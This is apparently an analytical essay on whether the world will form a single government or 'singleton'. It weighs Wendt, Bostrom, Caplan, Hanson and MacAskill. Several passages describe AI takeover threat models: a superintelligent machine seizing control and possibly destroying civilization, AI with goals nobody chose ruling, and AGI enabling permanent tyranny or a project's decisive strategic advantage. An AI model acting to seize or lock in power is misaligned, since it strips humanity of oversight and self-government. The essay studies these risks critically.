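Jebari and Adler use Wendt's theory to defend the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. The hypothesis matters to people who want to protect the long-term future because, if the risk stayed high, preventing a catastrophe today would usually only postpone it. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If that risk never fell, the chance of disaster within a thousand years would be 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. The philosopher David Thorstad had complained that hardly anyone had given a reason to expect the risk to fall.

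Jebari and Adler's reason is that several theories predict what they call a world system of governance. They mean global institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war, settle disputes with an authority people accept, and make cooperation much easier. Wendt expects a world state. Deudney proposes shared control over the most dangerous weapons. Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to tie countries together until fighting becomes practically impossible. Any of these arrangements would count as a world system of governance.

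Such a system would reduce the risk of extinction partly by ending arms races, which make governments careless. The Soviet Union built a programme able to produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax. Jebari and Adler expect arms races to make states reckless with AI too, and think distrust also prevents adequate global regulation of it. They treat AI only as a danger that world governance would reduce, and do not consider how AI might affect whether we get world governance or what kind we get.

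Thorstad doubted that world unity would do much to prevent extinction. He argued that the American government already cares about roughly 4% of humanity, so a world government would have only about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler answer that the benefit comes mainly from removing the rivalry that creates the danger. This seems right, because a world government would have nobody to race against even if it cared no more about extinction than today's governments do.

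Jebari and Adler's claim that a world system is likely is less convincing. The theories agree less than they appear to, because Wendt thinks the loose union that liberals predict would be unstable, while Deudney rejects a centralized world state. Other realists expect none of these outcomes. John Mearsheimer argues that states will not submit to institutions that serve the strongest, and that oceans prevent any country from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler reply that satellites, long-range drones and cyberattacks have made oceans much less of an obstacle, but they leave the liberals to answer his point about institutions.

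At Ord's rate, the chance of disaster before a world state arrives is about 31% if it takes two centuries, the late end of Wendt's guess. Jebari and Adler think a world state is more likely to take centuries than millennia, partly because world trade grew from about 25% of global output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. They count only extinction, and a world tyranny that kept everyone alive would do well by that measure, so their argument gives no reason to prefer Wendt's world of equals to an empire.

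### What AI does to the argument

AI could speed up the process that Wendt describes. He expects military competition to make war ever more destructive, and AI that designs weapons or breaks into computer networks would fit that pattern. If such systems spread widely, small states and private groups could threaten the great powers, and Wendt expects this kind of threat to push great powers into a world state.

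But military competition rewards both destructive weapons and technology for watching people, predicting what they will do and stopping them. Nothing in Wendt's theory implies that the weapons must improve faster than the technology for control. If a few actors keep control of the most capable AI, the weak might become less able to threaten the strong.

Cheap control by machines would undermine Wendt's main reason for thinking that domination cannot last. Suppose a ruling state would lose 6 units a year by sharing power, but must spend 9 on soldiers and police to hold its subjects down. It would do better to share power. If machines could do the same work for 2, it would do better to keep holding its subjects down. Soldiers also want recognition themselves and might come to sympathize with the people they police, but machines would not.

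Wendt could answer that unequal rule would still fail eventually, but that might take an extremely long time. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of falling within 69 years. If automated coercion cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, that period would grow to about 6,900 years.

Wendt's other reason does not depend on how hard the slave is to control, since Hegel's master is dissatisfied either way. It is much less reliable, however, if rulers can get the recognition they want from one another. It would not apply to an AI system that held power itself, unless the system wanted recognition.

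AI could therefore make anarchy too dangerous to keep while also removing the pressure on a world ruler to treat its subjects as equals. It could matter a great deal whether states agree to share authority before AI makes coercion easy. If they do, they can build institutions to restrain whoever controls the machines. If they don't, the strongest state will have less reason to agree, and the empire that Wendt regards as a temporary stage could last for thousands of years.

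## Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's singleton is a world order with one supreme decision-making agency. Unlike Wendt's world state, it does not need its subjects to accept its right to rule, only the power to do so. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) proposes the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls the question open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not.

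### Two powers and many forms

The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It does not have to use these abilities, so an agency that could set everyone's taxes but leaves that to others still qualifies.

A democratic world republic could have both powers, and so could a dictator, a superintelligent machine, or a human mind copied into a computer and greatly enhanced. Bostrom also allows two forms with no headquarters. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to share the same basic values, and he counts the values and the people who hold them as a single agency. In the other, a moral code spreads because it requires its followers to favour one another. For example, merchants who follow the code might give better terms to anyone else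 who does. While they are few, an outsider loses little by ignoring the code, but once they dominate the market, staying out is expensive. If followers can detect cheats, self-interest may lead everyone else to adopt the code. Software or chips might one day enforce it.

A world state can fail to be a singleton. A government might rule everyone on Earth while an independent colony on Mars had the means to destroy it. Wendt's world state might also fail to be one if the national armies it relied on turned against it.

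A singleton also need not be a state. Bostrom thinks people might hardly notice a superintelligent machine from day to day if it only enforced a few background conditions, such as security. It would have no citizens and no claim to legitimacy. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues add in *Singleton*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, that a singleton might destroy civilization when it came to power, which would leave nobody to govern.

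### Problems that a singleton could solve

Bostrom groups these forms under one name because all of them could solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and nearly everyone ends up worse off. Arms races are a familiar example, and they are costly even if no war follows.

Competition can also change how people live. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the spread of farming as an example. A given area of land feeds more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers tended to win fights with them over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Farming spread this way without anyone choosing it for humanity, even though early farmers were sicker and worse nourished. Bostrom fears that competition among future people or machines could likewise favour traits that hardly anyone wants. A singleton could prevent this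 by changing which traits give an advantage.

The economist Robin Hanson modelled a similar race in space. Colonists who devote everything to reaching the next star get there before those who stop to enjoy the last one, so the race uses up resources that could have served other purposes. A singleton could divide up the territory beforehand.

Bostrom's other example is a state or small group that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm or rob everyone else. Such a group might itself become a singleton, which would make the danger very similar to the proposed remedy. He argues that a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more fairly.

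Independent parties can solve some of these problems without a singleton. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who in the 1970s drew lots for numbered fishing spots and then moved along one spot each day. They watched one another and needed no outside police. Governments have also cooperated to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These agreements can survive some cheating, because one fisher who cheats does little harm. The case for a singleton is stronger in an arms race, where a single cheat might win outright. Even so, Assadi points out that if defence became much easier than attack, states could safely ignore what their rivals did.

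### No rival, refuge or example

When a single state goes bad, other states limit the damage. They may overtake it or invade it, and its people may emigrate or see that life is better elsewhere. Around three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many of those who stayed watched West German television. Under a bad singleton, people would have no outside state to flee to or compare with their own. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* similarly objects that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government.

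Suppose the world consists of ten countries with equal populations, each with an independent 10% chance of being a tyranny. On average, a tenth of humanity lives under tyranny, the same as under a singleton with a 10% chance of being tyrannical. But the chance that everyone lives under tyranny at once is one in ten under the singleton and one in ten billion with ten countries, so people in the divided world would nearly always have a free country to flee to.

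Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies going inside it. This would give people places to move to and examples to copy, but only for as long as the singleton allowed it.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson raises a different worry, that a world government might decay with no competitor to replace it. He notes that large software systems become harder to change as their parts grow more dependent on one another, until someone replaces them. He sees similar decay in legal systems, ageing firms and empires, and notes that industries with very few firms innovate much less. Bostrom had already warned against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid as a large human bureaucracy, and a machine might well be less rigid. Internal competition would also help, but it would put pressure only on the parts of the system, not on the agency at the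 top. Hanson leaves open whether a simple, modular world government could avoid rot.

He also fears that a world government might commit civilizational suicide. If it had a 0.1% chance per century of making a fatal decision, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years, whereas independent civilizations would be unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. One reply is that governments do not change their minds at random, and a constitution can require a decision to survive several elections. Another is that war between states is much more likely to kill everyone, and a world government would end it. These are good answers to the fear of a deliberate decision to die, but they don't help much against a slow decline that nobody decides on.

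In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says that he had overlooked the most worrying case, a competent world government with badly chosen goals. He thinks present forms of government are too incompetent to run the whole world for long. But he has proposed a system called futarchy, in which voters choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If it works as well as he hopes, a world futarchy might last. If its goal were to preserve itself and keep its residents content, it could suppress every rival while the population shrank towards extinction.

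### The trend towards larger units

Bostrom's historical argument is that people have organized themselves at ever higher levels, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international organizations. Wendt cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. It has about 200 states today.

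The early figure is very rough. In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro put the all-time peak at about half a million, around 1500 BC, which is inconsistent with 600,000 five centuries later. But the fall is so large on either figure that the difference hardly matters.

It is much harder to say when the number will reach one. A fall from 600,000 to 200 in about 3,000 years means the number halved every 260 years on average. At that rate, getting from 200 to one would take about 2,000 more years. *World State Formation* (Chase-Dunn, 1990) reports that Carneiro had predicted a much earlier date. Another difficulty is that a plain count treats a tiny island state and China as equals, so *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) uses an "effective number" that gives large states more weight. By the usual formula, if one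 state had 90% of the world's people and ten others had 1% each, the effective number would be about 1.2 instead of 11.

| Method | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|
| Carneiro's forecast from the last two thousand years, as Chase-Dunn reports it | Most probably by about 2300 |
| Constant rate of decline from 600,000 communities to 200 | About 4000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, by area | About 3700 |
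| Taagepera and Nemčok, by population | About 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, combined estimate | By 4600 |

Taagepera and Nemčok warn that "projections are not predictions" and that the number and size of states have often changed greatly within a single century. By 2005 Carneiro also said that a world state would take hundreds of years, maybe thousands, though he still called the trend irresistible.

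The number of states has risen since 1945. The United Nations had 51 founding members and now has 193. Some of the newcomers, such as Sweden and Switzerland, were old states that joined late, but most were former colonies or parts of countries that broke up. Chase-Dunn notes that decolonization reduced the average size of states. He describes the long trend as a staircase, in which empires rise and collapse but an occasional one is far larger than any before it. Eighty years of fragmentation could be one of the temporary dips in this pattern. A defender of the trend can also note that international organizations multiplied over the same period, though hardly any can coerce a powerful state.

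The cause of the trend matters more than its slope. Carneiro thought the main cause was war between groups that had no room to escape. In the Amazon forest, defeated villagers could move away and plant new fields, so villages stayed independent. In the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on both sides, the defeated had to stay and submit, and the winners built chiefdoms and then states. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* also emphasizes selection through warfare. If conquest drove the trend, nuclear weapons may have stopped it, because no state can safely conquer a nuclear power. Mergers by consent have been much rarer than conquests. Carneiro told an interviewer that societies never give up sovereignty voluntarily, which is an overstatement, because the American states and the members of the European Union gave up some of theirs.

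Against this trend, Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. The closest precedents are what the political scientist David Wilkinson calls universal empires, which conquered every significant rival in their own part of the world. Chase-Dunn reports that Wilkinson counted 23 of these empires, which lasted about 200 years on average, compared with about 380 years for the 15 systems of competing states that Wilkinson could date. These figures suggest that keeping a region united was harder than uniting it, but the comparison is uncertain because Chase-Dunn thinks Wilkinson counted some systems as competitive when one or two empires dominated them.

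### Technology, a decisive lead and catastrophe

Bostrom expects better surveillance, lie detection, communications and AI to make a singleton easier to form. He adds that they might make it permanent by stopping challengers before they could organize. These technologies do make a singleton more feasible, but they give little reason to expect one, because each existing state could also use them to strengthen its own rule. The world would then have many secure states instead of one. Reliable lie detection might even make a singleton less necessary, since rivals who could prove their intentions would find it easier to trust one another's promises.

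A breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) could give one agency a decisive strategic advantage. The nearest historical comparison, the industrial revolution, offers little support for the hypothesis. Assadi says that it raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. Britain built a huge empire but never ruled its European rivals, which also industrialized. However, a similar jump today could take a country from 15% to about 95%. Even then, a poor country with nuclear weapons might hold out, unless the leading country could block its missiles. Hanson doubts that one AI project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. The usual reply is that an intelligence explosion would keep widening the project's lead. Such a lead could produce a singleton within years, rather than the centuries that the historical trend would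 need.

Catastrophe could also create demand for a singleton. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Yet those wars killed tens of millions of people, and neither organization could compel a great power to act. The First World War also increased the number of states by breaking up the Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires. A worse disaster might persuade governments to go further, or it might leave them too weak and suspicious to agree. Bostrom accepts that people might sensibly resist a singleton if the drawbacks and risks of creating one outweighed the benefits.

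### Secrecy, distance and threats that nobody can prevent

Bostrom says that wider use of cryptography, especially as more of life moves online, could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control. Encryption can hide messages and money from a ruler, but it is much less useful for hiding an army or a chip factory. It would therefore hinder a singleton that needed to read everyone's messages more than one that only had to control heavy weapons.

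Distance is a more serious obstacle. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a government on Earth would learn of a rebellion there over four years late, and its forces would take even longer to arrive. By Carneiro's reasoning, Earth now resembles a Peruvian valley because the losers of a war have nowhere to go. Space colonies would let them move away, as they could in the Amazon. Bostrom accepts that several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. A singleton that formed before people left Earth might still keep them united by sending out copies of one machine, provided the copies' goals never diverged.

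*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects to Bostrom's definition, which requires a singleton to be able to prevent any threat to its existence. The universe may run out of usable energy, or a change in the structure of empty space might spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If any such event is unavoidable, no agency has this power and no singleton is possible. The objection is correct if "any threat" has no exceptions. The obvious repair is to count only threats from other agents, which are the ones that matter for ending anarchy. But it is also hard to establish that an agency can defeat every possible rival, coup or rebellion. Outsiders might believe for centuries that they lived under a singleton and learn otherwise only when somebody overthrew it.

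### Whether anything could refute the hypothesis

The hypothesis sets no deadline, and its concept of an agency is very broad. Pablo, in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires only that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent". By that standard, a peaceful world of independent countries with similar values might count as a singleton, although political scientists would still call it anarchy. Shared values fit Bostrom's own definition badly, because it is unclear who would collect taxes or stop a rebel who did not share those values.

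A broad hypothesis can be probable even if every specific version is unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the final outcome has a 20% chance of being a world government, a 20% chance of being a ruling machine and a 15% chance of being a shared moral code or set of values. A singleton is then 55% likely, but anyone who predicted one of these forms would probably be wrong. The forms also call for different precautions. A world government needs elections and courts, while a ruling machine needs to have the right goals before it takes power. A shared moral code has no central authority that someone could seize.

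Evidence about one form of singleton also does not carry over to another. The historical growth of states is relevant to whether there will be a world government, but it is almost no evidence about whether cultures will converge on the same values. A narrower claim would be easier to test, for example that by 2200 a single organization will be able to stop any government on Earth from building weapons that the organization has forbidden. People could check in 2200 whether this was false, whereas the original hypothesis could remain unrefuted for as long as intelligent life survived.

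## Worldwide surveillance and the risk of permanent tyranny

An organization that could stop any government from building forbidden weapons would have enormous power, so people would need a very good reason to create one. Bostrom offers a reason in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one more through luck than care, and they cannot uninvent a technology.

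His main example is a variation on nuclear history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea and he could not have warned them without revealing it. No government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Among billions of people, hundreds would probably have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom or from curiosity.

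### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even crimes that nearly everyone condemns, and they cannot reliably solve coordination problems with one another when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. The concept is broader than anarchy between states because it includes the limits of each state's control over its own people.

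Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Bostrom's name for it | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
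|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Policing that stops nearly every attempt, in every country |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | An authority that can restrain states |
| Worse global warming | Very many people each do slight, profitable damage that adds up to a disaster | An authority that can make every state regulate it |
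| Surprising strangelets | A technology that seemed safe causes a disaster by accident | More caution, if those who follow are cautious too |

The last name refers to an imaginary physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. A real miscalculation shows why Bostrom includes accidents. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Fortunately, other scientists had been right in the 1940s when they calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

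Bostrom considers less drastic remedies before he turns to policing and world governance. He thinks halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would hardly help against easy nukes. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to commit mass murder might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastating civilization with a future weapon would take one such person or thousands, and he treats each factor of ten in that range as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of potential killers helps only if the original number was enough to devastate civilization and half that number is not. On a logarithmic scale, a halving is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so if the possibilities span four factors of ten, the risk falls by about 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5%.

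This leaves extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others, even if it refused because it valued their privacy.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates this level of policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. AI software interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder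 of other ways people might use it.

He calculates that the system could cover everyone for less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year. The total for the 2019 population would be about $1.1 trillion, which is below 1% only if output is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. He thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

Worldwide surveillance would also lead to accusations against innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, a world of eight billion people has 8,000 of them, and this policy would jail 800,000 innocent people. That is less than a tenth of the number of people in prison today, so a frightened public might well accept the policy. The greater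 danger is that the people who run the system could decide whom to accuse.

Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives people one strong reason to want better surveillance and global governance, but he explicitly declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them. He does not recommend building the panopticon, though readers can easily miss this. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the panopticon Bostrom's plan, and its author later conceded that the wording was sloppy.

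A surveillance system would take years to build, but a blogger could explain how to misuse a new discovery within days of its publication. Governments might therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to switch it on.

His threshold for devastation weakens the case for taking that risk. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. The world could probably recover from losing 15% of its population too, but it might never recover from a tyranny with perfect surveillance. However, since nobody can uninvent a black ball, the disaster could keep recurring until someone found a defence.

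### How earlier tyrannies ended

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan considered how long such a tyranny might last. Totalitarian governments, such as those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao, try to control nearly every part of life. Caplan writes that the twentieth century's most brutal governments killed more than 100 million civilians. He argues that they could have stayed in power with a small fraction of that brutality, and that they used the rest to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants.

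None of the main totalitarian regimes lasted very long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after twelve years. The Soviet government killed far fewer people after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese people resume fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

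His answer, which he summarized on Econlib (2005), depends on the problem of succession. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the one before. If the regime shuts its future leaders off from freer countries, it falls dangerously behind those countries in wealth and weapons. If it lets its future leaders learn from those countries, they see that people there live better, and they lose faith in the regime. Caplan thinks this happened to Mikhail Gorbachev's generation of Soviet leaders. He argued on Econlib (2009) that with strict internal security and nuclear weapons, Soviet communism could have lasted forever.

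North Korea's history supports that judgement. The country is much poorer than South Korea, yet its ruling family has passed power from father to son twice. The regime has survived falling behind economically because isolation has helped keep its people obedient and its weapons deter invasion. The example of other countries and competition with them therefore seem to be weaker checks on tyranny than the Soviet case suggests, although North Korea has also relied on China for support.

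A totalitarian world government would have no foreign rivals, so it would not face even these checks and could accept poverty and stagnation in order to stay in power. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession as the main technological one. He suggests, for example, that a regime might use genetic testing to identify people predisposed to dissent.

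He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. This estimate already accounts for the chance that no world government ever forms. If the chance that one forms is 20%, the chance that it would become a lasting tyranny is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%, because a totalitarian world government is one kind of world government.

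On these numbers, deliberately creating a world government would raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 5% to 25%. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the change is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 20 percentage points. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of one in six per century could easily believe it would. Caplan would not believe this, because nuclear war was the only other danger in the book that worried him. But the 25% is an average over world governments that a conqueror imposes and those that free countries design with care, and the second kind might be much less likely to turn tyrannical.

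### How AI could remove the remaining limits

Without AGI, even a world regime would have to rely on people, who age, die, change their minds and sometimes rebel. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove each of these limits, so that an institution could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years.

The institution would first have to preserve its goals. A written constitution records its founders' words, but later generations cannot ask them how those words apply to a case they never imagined. An AI system could learn a founder's views in great detail and judge new cases as the founder would have. The institution could store the system and restart it whenever it needed a ruling.

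Stored data can decay, but digital error correction almost eliminates this problem. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. The copies must fail independently, so the institution would spread them around the world so that no single earthquake or attack could destroy them all. Voting can't correct a mistake that was in the goals from the start, because every copy would contain it.

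An AI system might also change its values as it learned about the world, even if its memory worked perfectly. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies, give them the facts in different orders and check whether they agreed. Other systems could supervise those that needed to remember more than regular resets allowed. If an argument kept changing the copies' conclusions, the institution could ban it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

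A dominant institution could enforce its rule with AI systems that shared its goals and so would not desert it the way soldiers and police sometimes desert a government. Ordinary people might still rebel, but the institution could build loyal machines that far outnumbered them. It would only need to watch people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, organizing a serious rival or leaving to settle in space.

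AI rulers would not grow old either, which would solve Caplan's problem of succession. Ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, according to an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite. The estimate is low because dictators today usually lose power in some other way before they die of old age. If AI also prevented coups, revolts and foreign invasions, ageing would be one of the few checks left on a dictator, and removing it would matter much more.

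*AGI and Lock-in* describes what is feasible but does not estimate how likely it is. Its most confident claim is that a regime could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. The argument also assumes that people will learn to give AI systems goals reliably, which they cannot yet do. A regime that already dominated the world would face an easier version of this problem than today's developers do, because it could test its systems slowly and ban competing ones. If people never learned to set AI systems' goals reliably, systems with goals that nobody chose might rule instead.

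A dominant government could become permanent without anyone deciding at the start that it should. It might invest only in surviving the next few decades, then use that time to secure the next few centuries. Its subjects might never notice when their future became fixed.

### Rulers who no longer need the ruled

Governments could stop answering to their people long before anyone built such an institution. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did that work more cheaply, a state could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

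If workers' taxes provided 80% of a government's revenue, a strike by half of all workers would cost it 40%. If AI companies paid 90% and workers only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%, and machines would keep most services running. Citizens would still have the vote, but they would have much less power to resist a government that ignored or cancelled elections.

Political scientists have made a similar argument about governments that live on oil revenue. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests that countries that have strong institutions before AI makes them rich may keep those institutions. However, Norway's government still needs its people to work and serve in the army, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

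Kulveit and colleagues suggest that tyranny could arise without anyone seeking it, because companies and governments that keep people in charge may lose out to those that do not. Bostrom considers a more deliberate tyranny, in which robot workers and AI police remove a ruler's practical reasons not to kill large numbers of subjects. He adds that the ruler would also have less reason to kill them, since the police could keep order without massacres and automation could make everyone rich at little cost. The result might be a comfortable tyranny with few martyrs and no way to change the government.

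### Fear of catastrophe as a path to world government

Some critics think that seeking protection from catastrophe could itself lead to tyranny. Caplan's chapter, which he quoted on Econlib (2008), warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday might become the justification for world government. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has brought a similar warning to a much larger audience. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he said that people's usual answer to nuclear weapons, AI and other great dangers is some form of world government. He describes the threat in Christian terms, as an Antichrist who takes power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Thiel accepts that technology could cause a catastrophe, but thinks a totalitarian world state should be counted among the great dangers too.

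This is a reasonable demand. If someone counts every way technology could end civilization but assumes that the authority meant to prevent this will behave well, they are comparing a realistic danger with an ideal remedy. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours likewise warns that totalitarians could capture institutions built to monitor dangerous technologies, though it does not think this particularly likely.

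Caplan goes further and argues that doing nothing is often better than people think. He writes that countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while many that waged total war on it stifled growth or even starved. But a poor country has decades to learn from its mistakes and from its neighbours, while a country facing an engineered pandemic might have only weeks.

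Refusing all global authority does not prevent tyranny either. Rival states may race to build AI, and the winner could impose its rule without persuading anyone that doomsday is near. Surveillance can also grow because it is convenient, or because governments fear crime and foreign enemies. Bostrom adds that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a cruder one that governments would rush into during a crisis. This reply works only if the careful project has safeguards that would survive the next crisis.

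### Safeguards and their weak points

Bostrom mainly proposes dividing control of surveillance. A system could require permission from several independent parties before revealing anything, and then show each official only the information needed for their task. He also imagines sending a suspicious recording, with names removed, to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and passing it to the authorities if at least 10 of them think it deserves investigation. This safeguard would fail when people were most frightened. If each citizen had an independent 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, the authorities would see about 3% of recordings of innocent people, but they would see about 55% if fear raised that chance to 10%.

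The parties also have to be independent in practice. Ten agencies whose directors all owe their jobs to one president are effectively a single party. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. A would-be tyrant would then have to seize equipment in several countries as well as win a legal argument. But spreading powerful AI also gives more people the chance to misuse it, which is the danger that led Bostrom to consider surveillance.

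Another safeguard is a limited mandate. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that an overwhelming majority condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization, not the power to run schools or set taxes. But legal limits may not hold, because whoever runs a system that monitors every conversation can use it to find dissent as easily as bomb plots. Limits on the equipment itself are harder to evade. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need DNA synthesis machines. An inspector at those companies might catch someone ordering a deadly virus but could not read the world's private messages. Such measures protect against only some black balls, but they create much less power for a tyrant to capture.

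A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. The US Congress attached one to sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent, and it renewed the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020. Lawmakers find it hard to end a power while the fear that justified it remains. A world authority could require a large majority for renewal, so that a minority could end the power by voting against it. But if the danger were real, that minority could demand concessions by threatening to leave everyone exposed. And if the authority controlled the machines that enforced its laws, someone would still have to make it stop using the power once the power expired.

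A right of exit for states suits a market like the European Union better than a system for policing dangerous weapons, because a country that left could endanger all the others. A right of exit for individuals is easier to combine with global security. People could move between regions that were all bound by a ban on a few weapons but otherwise governed themselves. This right would be secure only if the regions kept enough power, such as control of their own borders, police and computing, to stop the central authority from abolishing it.

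## A first AGI project that becomes a world government

Divided control and rights of exit can protect people from a world authority only if somebody builds them in before the authority has power. That may never happen if the authority starts as a research project. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having founded it as one. They present the argument as work in progress and don't estimate how likely this outcome is.

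### From a research project to world rule

MacAskill and Hadshar assume that people can align AGI, which means making it pursue the goals they give it. Their argument then has four steps.

1. The project controls its AGI. Somebody has to decide what the system should do, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would also settle unclear cases and approve changes, so it would control later systems too.
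2. An intelligence explosion quickly turns AGI into superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, unless others act fast. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed or sabotage their AI research.
4. The project decides what happens next. It could publish its models or hand them to elected leaders, but nobody could make it do so.

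How likely this is depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how much outside help the project needs. If the project needed new chips from another country, for example, that country would have some leverage.

Whether the project becomes a world government also depends on who runs it. A company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its own government has far more force and can monitor it and take it over. A government has no higher authority above it, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). A coalition of governments would have fewer rivals and might own the entire chip supply chain. Outsiders would therefore find it hardest to stop a coalition, which is the kind of project MacAskill and Hadshar recommend.

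Many people in the AI industry expect something similar. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and documents it with statements from its supporters. One supporter, the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote in 2024 that a lead of a few months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion.

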